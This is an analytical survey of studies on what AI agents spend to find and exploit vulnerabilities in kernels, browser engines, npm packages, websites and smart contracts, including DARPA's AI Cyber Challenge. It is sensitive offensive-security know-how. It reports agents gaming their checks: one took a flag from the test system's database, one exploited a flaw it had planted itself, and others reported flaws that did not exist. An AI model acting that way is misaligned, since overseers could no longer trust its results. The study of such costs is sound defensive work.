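An attacker who can crash a program still has to turn the crash into control over it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) tested this step on 898 vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's V8 engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it began roughly where the agent in *Patch-to-PoC* finished. It had two hours to retrieve a secret that it could reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. Another agent then checked that the exploit used the intended flaw.

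In the main test, the researchers switched off standard defences such as the random placement of programs in memory. The most successful model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote 157 exploits, but the paper doesn't give its cost. For each of the other models, the paper gives the average cost over the tasks the model solved and the average over all 898 tasks. The cost per exploit has to be calculated from the second average.

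| Model | Exploits | Average cost, solved tasks | Average cost, all tasks | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $22.99 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $12.20 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | $8.08 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | $3.75 | $6.39 | $1,435 |

Counting only the money spent on solved tasks reverses the models' ranking by cost per exploit. On that measure, GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, appears cheapest at $3.75 because it solved only a few tasks that needed little work. Its cost per exploit is the highest of the four models, although that estimate is very uncertain because it is based on four successes. GPT-5.5 has the lowest cost per exploit but appears most expensive on solved tasks, at $22.99, a figure that leaves out more than 90% of the money spent per exploit.

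GPT-5.5 exploited 22 of the 193 kernel flaws in *ExploitGym*. If its runs on all 193 cost as much as its average run, each exploit cost about $300, around 40 times the $7.18 for a crash in *Patch-to-PoC*. Both studies drew their kernel flaws from kernelCTF and Syzbot but used different models, scaffolds and time limits, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. The agents in *ExploitGym* were also given the crashing input, so the $300 excludes the cost of finding it.

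An ordinary customer also could not have gotten the $259 price, because Wang and colleagues had special access to models with their safeguards turned off. Under the standard prompt, OpenAI's default filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's exploit attempts.

Exploiting a smaller target can cost much less. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, published by the security researcher Sean Heelan in January 2026, describes an experiment with QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. One of his agents had earlier found an unreported vulnerability in it, so there was no public exploit for the models to have memorised. Heelan asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to exploit the flaw in six scenarios, which varied in the defences switched on and in the goal, such as opening a command line or writing a file. The agents wrote more than 40 different exploits.

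Each run had a limit of 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5, and each agent made ten runs. That was enough for every task except the hardest, in which GPT-5.2 had to write a file with several defences blocking the usual ways of doing so. The successful run took a little over three hours, used 50 million tokens and cost about $50. But Heelan ran four agents on the task in parallel, and he puts the true cost closer to $150.

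The post gives no total cost, but the limits allow a rough upper estimate. If both agents made ten runs in each of the six scenarios and every run cost $30, the total was $3,600, or $90 for each of 40 exploits. The actual cost was probably much lower, since the agents solved most of the tasks in less than an hour. By comparison, an exploit by GPT-5.5 for the V8 engine in *ExploitGym* cost about $237 even with the defences off, assuming those runs cost the average amount. Heelan notes that QuickJS has at most a tenth of the code of the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, so his results may not apply to them. His figures also exclude the cost of finding the vulnerability.

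Checking these exploits cost almost nothing. For one goal, a program waited for a network connection from QuickJS, which cannot normally make one, so a connection meant that the exploit had worked. Heelan considers such cheap, reliable checks one reason exploit writing suits agents so well.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Lu and Chen, whose results for OpenCode and Cybench appear in the first section, tested two more scaffolds on the same ten tasks, which used real flaws in C and C++ programs. The agent received the source code and the location where the program reads its input, but no description of the flaw. Any crash counted as a success. The costs below include failed runs.

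| Scaffold | Model | Solved out of 10 | Bill | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 8 | $21.43 | $2.68 |
| EnIGMA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | $49.34 | $9.87 |

DeepSeek's model was cheaper than GPT-5.5 in OpenCode but more expensive in the other two scaffolds, so the table doesn't show which model is cheaper at finding a crash.

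Lu and Chen suggest that part of the difference comes from how scaffolds handle a long history. EnIGMA and Cybench cut off old text, so the agent may lose what it has learned about the program and have to read the code again. Cutting the history may also reduce the savings from cached text. The study made 100 runs with these two scaffolds, some of them with added tools. In 34 of those runs there was no sign that the agent had tried out an input, and all 34 failed.

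The added tools were four existing methods for making agents more efficient, and their effects also depended on the scaffold. PAgent, which shows the agent which parts of the code its input reached, cut Cybench's total cost from $49.34 to $15.25 and raised the number of solved tasks from five to six, so the cost per solved task fell to $2.54. In EnIGMA, the same tool raised the total cost from $4.21 to $7.74. With CodeGraph, a searchable map of the code, EnIGMA cost $58.22 and solved only two tasks, or $29.11 each. Across scaffolds and tools, the same model on the same ten tasks cost from $0.86 to $29.11 per solved task.

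With one run per task, chance accounts for some of that range, but *BountyBench* shows a similar effect on 40 tasks. Given the details of the flaw, o3 solved 19 tasks in Codex for about $34 ($1.77 each) and 15 in the researchers' own scaffold for $196 ($13.06 each). The Codex cost is an estimate, because Zhang and colleagues could see only the total charge for all their Codex runs and had to divide it among the types of task. A published cost per exploit therefore applies only to the combination of model and scaffold that was tested.

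### Ten cents per package

The lowest costs come from LLMVD.js, the system for finding flaws in JavaScript packages described in the first section. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* explains the low cost. The system used GPT-5-mini, a small model, and the programs were also small. Nine out of ten packages in the public benchmarks had less than about 32,000 tokens of code. The system received only the source code and instructions for recognising four kinds of flaw. One stage listed suspicious places in the code, two more discarded unlikely ones and worked out what an attack would need, and the last wrote exploits and ran them. If no exploit passed the automatic test, the system started again, making up to three attempts in total.

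The paper's average of $0.050 per valid exploit is useful to somebody who wants many exploits, even if several are for the same package. Somebody who wants to break into as many packages as possible needs the total cost, including failures, divided by the number of packages exploited. The published $0.084 per exploited package leaves out the failures, but the average of $0.089 per package scanned can be used to estimate the full cost. Of 517 packages with known vulnerabilities, 433 had an exploit that passed manual inspection, so each exploited package cost about $0.11. Of the 260 recently published packages, only 36 had one, at about $0.64 each.

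The $0.64 average depends on how the researchers chose the 260 packages. They searched 17,151 packages for suspicious code patterns and took a sample of the matches. The cost also varied widely by type of flaw. In 17 of the recent packages, the system found valid command injections, which let an attacker run operating-system commands, for roughly $0.26 per package. It found only one valid case of prototype pollution, in which an attacker changes properties shared by all objects in a program, and searching 65 packages for it cost about $9.

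In the test sets with known vulnerabilities, prototype pollution also produced most of the false successes. Manual inspection rejected the exploits for 69 packages, 41 of which had this kind of flaw. In 34 of the 41, the exploit passed the shared object directly to the package, which a real attacker normally cannot do. The automatic test accepted these exploits because they produced the right effect. Inspection makes the lower numbers credible, but token costs don't include it, and at $50 an hour, eleven cents would pay for only about eight seconds of an inspector's time.

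Information about the flaw made exploits far cheaper in *BountyBench*, but not in a comparison of LLMVD.js with PoCGen, an earlier system that starts from the public report of a vulnerability. The researchers ran PoCGen with GPT-5-mini on 299 packages that LLMVD.js had also attempted. PoCGen produced valid exploits for 253 packages at an average cost of $0.097 per package tried, while LLMVD.js, without the reports, produced them for 268 at $0.085. The cost per exploited package was therefore about $0.115 with the report and $0.095 without it. The researchers attribute PoCGen's worse results to its scaffold, which sends the model long prompts with overlapping contents and, after a failure, several near-identical requests.

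### Websites with a hidden flag

Wiz, a cloud-security company, and Irregular, which tests AI models, built ten websites, each with a vulnerability modelled on a real incident. The agent received a site's address and had to find the flaw itself. It succeeded if it retrieved a flag, a secret piece of text that proves the attack worked. Agents built on three models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) solved nine of the ten, according to the companies' *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*.

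The published costs are per success and include failed runs. Six challenges cost less than $1 and three cost between $1 and $10. On those three, agents found the flag in 30% to 60% of runs, at around $2 a run, or $3.30 to $6.70 per success. The companies list bounties for some of the vulnerability types, including $27,500 for the type in one of the three more expensive challenges. As in *BountyBench*, comparing costs with bounties favours the agent, because it knew that the site had a flaw.

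The companies also tested agents that had to choose their own targets, by giving them the domain that hosted all the challenges and asking them to look for vulnerabilities anywhere. The cost per success rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5, because the agents jumped between sites and followed up fewer of their promising leads. They also found fewer of the flags. The increase therefore understates the cost of a complete search, since the challenges that the agents missed add no successes. The test covered ten sites that all contained a planted flaw, which is a very small area to search compared with a real company's network.

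Wiz Research and Irregular say that their figures exclude the cost of developing the agent, adapting it to a target and paying a human operator. They also doubt that real attacks would go as smoothly. Without a flag to look for, their agents reported flaws that did not exist and overstated the importance of minor ones. Flags are an imperfect test too, since one agent gave up on the website, found that it could access the test system's own database, and took the flag from there. The companies then blocked that access.

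An agent investigating a real intrusion made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding how the intruder had got into a customer's system. A human investigator found an administration page with a default password in about five minutes. Those five minutes would cost about $13 at the rate of $159 an hour that Happe and colleagues estimated for a hired tester. But the investigator had already watched the agent fail, and used a list of 350,000 possible page addresses, while the agent started with three directories found with a shorter list.

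### The figures side by side

The table gives one cost for each study. All the costs include failed runs, and most are calculated from the published data. Where a study tested several agents, the table shows only the one named.

| Study | Targets | What the agent received | What counted as a success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CVE-Bench*, agent team | 40 web applications | Public description | Any of eight attacks | about $68 per flaw |
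| *BountyBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 flaws with bounties | Details and the checking program | Exploit that fails on the repaired version | $2.34 |
| *Patch-to-PoC*, GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100 kernel flaws | The repair | Kernel crash | $7.18 |
| *ExploitGym*, GPT-5.5 | 898 flaws | Description and crashing input | Secret retrieved by running forbidden code | $259 |
| Heelan, GPT-5.2 | Hardest QuickJS task | A flaw with no public exploit | File written despite defences | about $150 |
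| Lu and Chen, OpenCode | 10 C and C++ flaws | Source code and entry point | Any crash | $0.86 |
| Node.js study, LLMVD.js | 517 packages with known flaws | Source code | Exploit that passes inspection | about $0.11 per package |
| Wiz Research and Irregular | 10 websites | Address of the site | Flag retrieved | under $1 to $10 |

The costs of $0.11 and $259 are for different kinds of task, so they are a poor guide to which agent is better value. The cheap successes were mostly in small packages, where an exploit may need only a few lines of JavaScript, while the expensive ones required control over programs such as a browser engine or the kernel. Agents given more information did not always have lower costs, either. Those in *ExploitGym* started with a crashing input but still had the highest cost in the table, because they had to achieve the most.

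### A median of $2.83

The best-known cost figures often come from headlines, which usually omit the denominator. Quantro Security's *The $3 Exploit*, a July 2026 press release, puts the median cost of a verified, working exploit for a publicly disclosed vulnerability at $2.83 and the median time at 11 minutes. It also calls the results proof-of-concept exploits, a term that can cover both a harmless demonstration and a working attack. Forkast, a news site, describes the $2.83 as computing expenses in a controlled research setting, so the figure excludes labor.

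As with the runs in *MobileCybench*, the total cost is hard to estimate from the median. Half of the exploits cost $2.83 or less, but the other half could have cost $3 or $300 each without changing the median.

The wording also suggests that the median covers only vulnerabilities for which the agents produced a verified exploit, which would leave out the cost of failures. In *Patch-to-PoC*, the average successful run with GPT-5.1 Codex Max cost $2.49, close to Quantro's figure, and failures added $4.69 per success. If Quantro's agents failed as often and at the same expense, its cost per exploit would rise from about $3 to more than $7, before any correction for using a median.

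*Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?*, a blog post by valmarelox, describes a system that produced ten working exploits for about $1 each. For each vulnerability, the system read the public description and the patch, wrote a small application that used the vulnerable package, and attacked that application. At one point it added its own flaw to the application and exploited that instead. The system now catches such cases by testing each exploit against the patched package, where an exploit for the right flaw should fail. The post does not give the number of vulnerabilities the system failed to exploit. If it failed on ten others at the same price, each working exploit cost about $2.

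## The DARPA competition of August 2025: the cost of building and running the system

Almost all the prices so far cover only tokens and leave out computing and engineering. DARPA, the US military's research agency, recorded what the seven finalists in its AI Cyber Challenge spent on models and on computing. It also gave each team a known sum for a year of development, so the competition allows a rough estimate of the costs that other studies omit.

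### Seven systems and 143 hours

The competition ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build a system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. Forty-two teams entered, and DARPA announced the results of the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by finalists and organisers, reports that the scored round lasted about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 on language models.

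The systems worked on 53 challenges based on real C and Java programs, such as the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers wrote most of the vulnerabilities themselves and planted them in the code, so that no model could have seen them in training. For some challenges a system had 12 hours to search the whole program, and for the others it had six hours to search a recent change. Systems could score with four kinds of result:

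| Result | What the system submitted | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | An input that triggers a flaw, usually by crashing the program | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A repair that leaves the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Alert assessment | A verdict on whether another tool's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A set of results that belong to the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The organisers gave more weight to results that save developers more time, and late submissions scored half as much as immediate ones. "Proof of vulnerability" here means the same as "proof of concept" in the earlier sections. No system had to write an exploit, so the competition's figures cover the cost of finding and repairing flaws, not of exploiting them.

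### What the $152 counts

The best-known figure from the final is $152 per "task success", meaning any of the four kinds of result. It comes from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that Carney, the competition's manager, presented at the ceremony. The slides also give total spending as $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successes.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives $152 as the average cost "per competition task" and compares it with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But seven systems with 53 challenges each make 371 attempts, which would cost an average of $968 each. The comparison with bounties is also flawed, because the competition counted even a correct yes-or-no verdict on an alert as a success.

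The number of successes is also much larger than the number of different results. Zhang and colleagues list how many submissions each team made, excluding duplicates, and the share that were correct. Multiplying the two gives 203 proofs of vulnerability, 99 patches, 91 bundles and a little under 40 alert assessments, or about 430 correct results, at an average cost of about $835 each.

The other 1,900 or so successes were probably duplicates. This is an inference from the totals, because the slides give neither the number of duplicates nor a rule for counting them. One team, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single planted flaw. If DARPA counted all of them, that flaw accounts for half of the successes behind the $152 figure. Other teams had duplicates too. The official results credit the winner, Team Atlanta, with 43 vulnerabilities, but *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues,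 2025) reports that 118 proofs in the team's logs passed the automatic check. Teams had little reason to hold back duplicates, since submitting them did not lower a system's accuracy score.

The same $359,000 gives very different prices depending on the unit:

| Unit | Number | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Success, as DARPA counted | about 2,360 | $152 |
| Correct result without duplicates | about 430 | $835 |
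| Vulnerability found, counted once per team | 203 | $1,770 |
| Different planted vulnerability found by any team | 54 | $6,650 |
| Different planted vulnerability patched by any team | 43 | $8,350 |

The $6,650 figure overestimates what one buyer would pay to check a program, because seven teams searched the same code and often found the same flaws. A buyer would normally run one system, so the $1,770 figure is closer. Both figures count all the spending as the cost of finding flaws, although the money also paid for the patches and the other results.

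The systems also found real flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA counted 18 of these in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Ordinary software has no planted flaws, so the whole cost of a search would fall on the real ones. If the teams had spent the same amount and found only the real flaws, each would have cost about $20,000 by DARPA's count or $14,400 by the later one, excluding the cost of confirming them. These figures may overstate the cost, since the systems spent much of their time proving and repairing planted flaws.

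There are two versions of DARPA's success rate because the organisers corrected the number of planted vulnerabilities. The slides give 54 of 70, or 77%. An editor's note on DARPA's article reduces the 70 to 63, which raises the share found to 86% and the share patched from 61% to 68%. The older number continued to appear, for instance in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode from September. The correction doesn't change the cost per vulnerability, because the number found is still 54. The corrected article also mistakenly gives 68% as the share of the *identified* vulnerabilities that teams patched. They patched 43 of the 54, which is 80%.

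### Computing cost more than the models

According to the slides, $82,000, or 23% of the total, was spent on models and the other 77% on cloud computing. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, published each team's spending. In the table below, the vulnerability counts come from Kim and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated. Lacrosse's spending also comes from Kim and colleagues, because the total listed for Lacrosse in the Trail of Bits table is less than the sum of the amounts that make it up.

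| Team | Models | Computing | Total | Vulnerabilities found | Model cost per vulnerability | Total cost per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $29,400 | $73,900 | $103,300 | 43 | $684 | $2,402 |
| Trail of Bits | $21,100 | $18,500 | $39,600 | 28 | $754 | $1,414 |
| Theori | $11,500 | $20,300 | $31,800 | 34 | $338 | $935 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $12,200 | $63,200 | $75,400 | 28 | $436 | $2,693 |
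| Shellphish | $2,900 | $54,900 | $57,800 | 28 | $104 | $2,064 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $1,100 | $38,700 | $39,800 | 41 | $27 | $971 |
| Lacrosse | $700 | $7,100 | $7,800 | 1 | $700 | $7,800 |

The total cost per vulnerability, including computing, was 36 times the model cost for 42-b3yond-6ug and less than twice the model cost for Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits spent 28 times as much on models per vulnerability as 42-b3yond-6ug, but 42-b3yond-6ug's total cost per vulnerability was only about 30% lower.

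Most of the computing power went to fuzzing, an older technique which runs a program repeatedly with random or slightly altered inputs until something goes wrong. It needs a great many processors but no language model. 42-b3yond-6ug built its system mainly around fuzzing and used models for supporting jobs. Team member lkmidas says in *Two-year Recap* that these jobs included writing scripts to generate starting inputs, judging alerts and repairing the flaws that fuzzing had found.

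Team Atlanta planned to use about 1,500 processor cores for each 12-hour challenge and 3,000 for each six-hour one, or about 18,000 core-hours per challenge. It reserved 80% of its cloud budget for this work, which came to about $1,250 per challenge, or about seven cents per core-hour. The remaining 20% covered storage, networking, monitoring and other overhead.

In a laboratory test by Zhang and colleagues, fuzzing without a model found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities in three rounds, using 8,906 core-hours. At seven cents per core-hour, that is about $620, or $18 per vulnerability. But this price depends on knowing about the flaws in advance. The researchers ran the fuzzing tools only on parts of the software that they knew contained a planted flaw, and stopped when they had found all the flaws there. The systems in the competition had to search everything.

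Language models probably mattered most for the 22 planted vulnerabilities that the finalists found but plain fuzzing missed in the test, 14 of them in Java programs. Dividing all $82,000 of model spending by these 22 gives about $3,700 each. That figure is too high, because the models also wrote the patches. Dividing by all 54 vulnerabilities gives about $1,500 each, but that count includes flaws that fuzzing alone could have found.

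Some teams spent little partly because their systems broke down. Wireshark, once prepared for testing, took up about a terabyte of disk space, which probably disabled the systems of Trail of Bits and Theori. Both teams stopped gaining many points partway through the round. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory and never recovered. Together, the seven teams spent 38% of the $945,000 available, and no team used up either allowance.

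*OSS-CRS* (2026), which is about reusing these systems after the competition, warns that a single system can spend more than $1,000 an hour if nothing limits its budget. Team Atlanta averaged about $720 an hour over the whole round, using software that divided the remaining money among the challenges and stopped each component when it reached its limit. A team has to build this kind of control before it can leave a system unattended for six days.

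### The year of development

Running its system cost Trail of Bits $1,414 per vulnerability. But each finalist had also received $2 million to spend the preceding year improving its system, according to Trail of Bits. Charged entirely to the final, that money raises the company's cost to

($2,000,000 + $39,600) / 28 = $72,843

per vulnerability, or about 51 times as much.

The $2 million is the size of an award. A team's actual costs could have been higher or lower, but the amount is plausible. lkmidas writes that about 15 people worked full-time on 42-b3yond-6ug's system, with a few hired programmers. At $100,000 a year, the salary that the Illinois group assumed for a security expert, 15 people would cost $1.5 million a year. Many of the 15 were students, who earn less, but salaried staff cost an employer more than their pay.

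Kim and colleagues report that, besides the award, each team could use $100,000 in cloud computing and $150,000 in model credits for development. Three unscored rehearsal rounds had budgets totaling up to $140,000 more. Using all of this would add $390,000 to a team's cost, or nearly $14,000 for each of 28 vulnerabilities.

Charging a year's work to one round of 143 hours makes sense only if nobody ever uses the system again. Amortisation means spreading a one-time cost over everything it helps to produce. If development costs D, running the system costs r per finding, and the system makes N findings in its lifetime, each finding costs

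D / N + r

With D at $2 million and r at $1,414, the result depends mostly on N:

| Findings in the system's lifetime | Development per finding | Running cost per finding | Total per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | $71,429 | $1,414 | $72,843 |
| 1,000 | $2,000 | $1,414 | $3,414 |
| 10,000 | $200 | $1,414 | $1,614 |

Running costs would equal development costs at about 1,400 findings, which would take 50 rounds as productive as the final. Trail of Bits would need 357 such rounds to reach 10,000 findings, at a running cost of about $14 million. The table also uses a constant r, but the organisers had filled the code with flaws. In real software with fewer flaws, r would be higher, so the total cost would rise and development would make up a smaller share of it.

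A very large N is not a safe assumption, because these systems need maintenance as the code around them changes. lkmidas says one component failed on a program written in a newer version of C, so the team had to rebuild it on a newer compiler and find a new way to trace which functions call which. When the organisers changed their rules or software, something in the system usually broke and took a day or two to repair. A user who wants 10,000 findings would have to keep paying for such work, so part of the development cost is a yearly expense.

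Testing took a lot of labour as well. 42-b3yond-6ug collected more than 200 old flaws from over 80 projects to practise on, but only about 80 of the flaws were usable. Trail of Bits estimates that the work on all seven systems took thousands of hours. That is probably an understatement, since 15 people working full-time for a year would spend about 30,000 hours on one system.

But much of this work would not help a later user. 42-b3yond-6ug built two components to avoid submitting duplicate patches, largely because the competition penalised duplicates. All seven systems are now open source, so a maintainer who downloads one does not have to pay the $2 million again. Trail of Bits also published a version of its system that runs on a laptop.

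The finalists' code is free, but putting it into use still costs money. DARPA offered each finalist up to $200,000, in steps of $10,000, to integrate its system into critical software. Zhang and colleagues point out that the finalists designed their systems for large cloud clusters, while many developers need a small system that runs on a single machine.

Writing a system may also have become cheaper. The team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, one of the smallest in the final, had AI write over 90% of its code. Its system came fourth and found 28 vulnerabilities, as many as Trail of Bits' system. But it cost $2,693 per vulnerability to run, more than any other system except Lacrosse's, and only 23% of its patches were correct.

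The strongest reason to expect lower development costs is that later users can often do without such elaborate systems. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code a crashing input for each of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and asked for repairs. It correctly patched 33 at a total token cost of $119.53, or $3.62 per correct patch. A small patching agent from Team Atlanta's system repaired 31 for $221.69, or $7.15 each. These figures exclude the cost of finding the flaws and a person-week of expert checking for each tool. At $50 an hour, the checking would add $2,000 per tool and raise Claude Code's cost to about $64 per repaired vulnerability. The checking was necessary because 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that passed the automatic tests were wrong.

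The researchers conclude that a system that reliably combined only ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three. Writing the agent would not take $2 million, since the agents of 2024 had as few as 85 lines of code. Reliability is harder to achieve, and the researchers attribute most of the gap between the teams' scores to whether their systems kept working. Much of the development money therefore seems to have gone into keeping a large system running without supervision, which matters less to someone who can restart a failed run by hand.

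The 28 vulnerabilities cost $1,414 each without the $2 million and about $73,000 each with it. Which figure to use depends on the decision being made. An agency deciding whether to fund a new system should include the $2 million, along with an estimate of how many findings the system will make. For a maintainer deciding whether to run an existing system, that money is already spent, and the relevant costs are installation, computing, tokens and checking. The same is true for an attacker who downloads the code.

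### What a token price covers

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits to support the finalists' development work, according to DARPA, and the organisers provided the model budget for the final. The $21,100 that Trail of Bits spent on models therefore measures its use at the providers' prices, and the company may not have paid that amount itself. A later user without credits would have to pay it.

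The finalists also had better access to Anthropic's models than most customers. The standard limits on how much text the models would process per minute were too low for seven large systems, so the organisers negotiated limits more than four times as high. Under the standard limits, a team would have had to work more slowly or use other models, even if it had money left.

The price of a token can also differ from what it costs to produce. A provider must eventually earn enough to pay for its chips, electricity, staff and model training, but at any given moment it can sell below cost to attract customers, or well above cost. Training is another amortised cost, since the provider pays for it once and spreads the expense over the tokens of all its customers. A buyer can ignore this and use the price, but the production cost is needed to estimate what a vulnerability costs society as a whole.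 It also matters to a provider that searches for vulnerabilities with its own models, because it does not pay list price for its own tokens.

Token counts alone don't predict cost well. In the final, Shellphish's models processed 4.7 billion input tokens and Team Atlanta's processed 4.1 billion, but Shellphish paid $2,900 and Team Atlanta $29,400. Team Atlanta's models produced three times as many output tokens, which explains part of the difference because output costs more than input. The choice of model and the use of cached text probably explain much of the rest. The logs behind these counts are incomplete, so the true ratio may differ. Trail of Bits used over three times as many input tokens as Team Atlanta but spent less, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its use of cheaper models.

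Some providers charge half price for requests that can wait a few hours, but this discount lowers only the part of the full cost spent on tokens. If Trail of Bits had paid half as much for its tokens, its running cost per vulnerability would have fallen from $1,414 to $1,038. For 42-b3yond-6ug, which made little use of models, the same discount would have lowered the cost only from $971 to $957.

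With a flat-rate subscription, the cost per exploit depends on how much of the allowance the buyer uses. Suppose a $200 monthly subscription covers work that would cost $2,000 at the normal price per token. A user who finds 20 exploits with the full allowance pays $10 for each, compared with $100 at the normal price. A user who needs only one exploit that month pays $200 for it and would have paid less by buying tokens.

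A team that runs an open model, which anyone can download, may not have to pay for tokens. Team Atlanta trained a version of Meta's Llama model to pick out the code that its patching agents needed to see, and ran it on rented machines with graphics processors. The team's accounts list this expense under computing. Only one finalist used its own model in the final, and Zhang and colleagues think the uncertain cost of training one deterred the others.

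Anyone who runs an open model pays by the hour, whether the machine is busy or not. If a server costs $20 an hour and completes 40 runs in that time, each run costs $0.50. If there is only enough work for four runs, each costs $5, although the model and the number of tokens per run are the same.

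## Smart contracts, 2025: cost set against money that could be taken

DARPA published what the finalists in its competition spent, but nobody knows what their findings would have been worth to an attacker. For most software, bug bounties are the nearest thing to a market price, but the value of an exploit can be measured more directly for smart contracts. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It holds money and pays it out according to its code, without a person approving each payment, so a flaw can let an attacker take the money. Researchers can copy the blockchain, run an exploit against the copy and count what the attacker would have gained.

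In November 2025, an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading application, by exploiting the way its code rounded numbers.

### From 9.4 million contracts to 2,849

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a study comparing an agent's cost with the amount of money it could have stolen. They worked in MATS and the Anthropic Fellows program, which help people enter AI safety research.

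The researchers first built SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models, with up to eight runs per contract, exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulation. The researchers could not calculate a profit from this because they had picked contracts already known to be vulnerable. Of the contracts attacked after the models' training data ended, the agents exploited 19, for up to $4.6 million, and two of the 19 accounted for 92% of the money. The amount an attacker could take depended mainly on how much the contract held and had almost no correlation with the complexity of its code.

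To measure profit, the researchers turned to contracts with no known flaws. They started with every contract that appeared on Binance Smart Chain, a large blockchain, over six months of 2025, and applied four filters:

| Condition | Contracts left |
|---|---|
| Deployed between 1 April and 1 October 2025 | 9,437,874 |
| Issues a coin that follows the common ERC-20 standard | 73,542 |
| Coin changed hands at least once in September | 39,000 |
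| Verified source code is public | 23,500 |
| At least $1,000 available for trading the coin on 3 October | 2,849 |

For each contract, the agent received its source code, its balances and a local copy of the blockchain. It could run commands, write exploit scripts, test them on the copy, and look up the best route for exchanging one coin for another. A run ended when the agent stopped or after 60 minutes.

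The agent began each run with a million BNB, the blockchain's own currency. Afterwards a program ran the finished exploit script and counted a success only if the balance had grown by at least 0.1 BNB, so a false report from the agent could not count. The threshold excluded tiny gains from ordinary price differences.

Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each made one run per contract, and both found the same two flaws. In the first contract, the developers forgot to mark a function that calculates users' rewards as read-only, so each call credited the caller with extra coins, which the agent sold for about $2,500. The second contract lets anyone launch a new coin and collects trading fees for the coin's creator. If the creator named no recipient for the fees, anybody could claim them. Together the exploits were worth $3,694.

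### A scan for $1.22, an exploit for $1,738

The published accounts cover the GPT-5 agent, which was the cheaper of the two:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Token bill for 2,849 runs | $3,476 |
| Cost per contract scanned | $1.22 |
| Cost per vulnerable contract found | $1,738 |
| Average revenue per exploit | $1,847 |
| Average profit per exploit | $109 |

The total profit was $218, a return of about 6% on the token bill.

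Much of the press coverage led with $1.22, the smallest of these numbers. Noda (2026), in *AI Agents Just Exploited $550M in Smart Contracts*, gives it as the cost "per attack" and says it pays for a scan and a working exploit. CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security* makes the same mistake in its headline, although the article gives the correct $1,738 per vulnerable contract. If an exploit cost $1.22, the agent would have spent $2.44 to earn $3,694. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* avoids the error by reporting the net gain of $109 per exploit.

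### Paying for contracts with nothing to find

An exploit cost 1,425 times as much as a scan because the agent found a flaw in only one of every 1,425 contracts. If the two successful runs cost the average amount, they made up $2.44 of the total, and the other $3,473 went to scanning contracts where the agent found nothing.

In earlier studies the success rate p measured how often an agent exploits a flaw that is certainly there. In a search of ordinary contracts, p is the product of two rates: the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, ρ, and the agent's success rate on those contracts, S. The cost per exploit becomes

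c / (ρ × S)

The scan shows only the product of ρ, the share of contracts with a flaw, and S, the agent's success rate on those contracts. That product was 2 in 2,849, or 0.07%. Nobody knows how many flaws the agent missed. Even with a perfect agent, the total cost would include scanning all the contracts without a flaw, so the cost per exploit stays high when ρ is very small.

Xiao and colleagues reply that an attacker could use better filters. Patterns in the compiled code or a contract's deployment history might show which contracts are not worth scanning. They call their costs a "rough upper bound" because their own filters were simple.

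The argument is sound but incomplete. The last filter removed 20,651 contracts, which would have cost about $25,000 to scan at $1.22 each. It probably lost little revenue, since an attacker cannot sell many stolen coins where there is less than $1,000 to buy them with. A further filter that removed half of the remaining contracts and kept both vulnerable ones would lower the cost per exploit to $869. If it also removed one of the vulnerable contracts, the cost would stay at $1,738. A filter lowers the cost per exploit only if it removes a larger share of the sound contracts than of the vulnerable ones, and nobody has shown how well a filter can do that when the flaws are still unknown.

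The researchers also expect costs to fall because newer models need fewer tokens. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens for a successful exploit fell by 70.2%. They conclude that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many exploits for the same money as six months before. That follows only if runs that find nothing became cheaper at the same rate, but the researchers measured only successful runs. If successful runs cost the average amount, they made up less than 0.1% of the bill.

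### How much two successes can show

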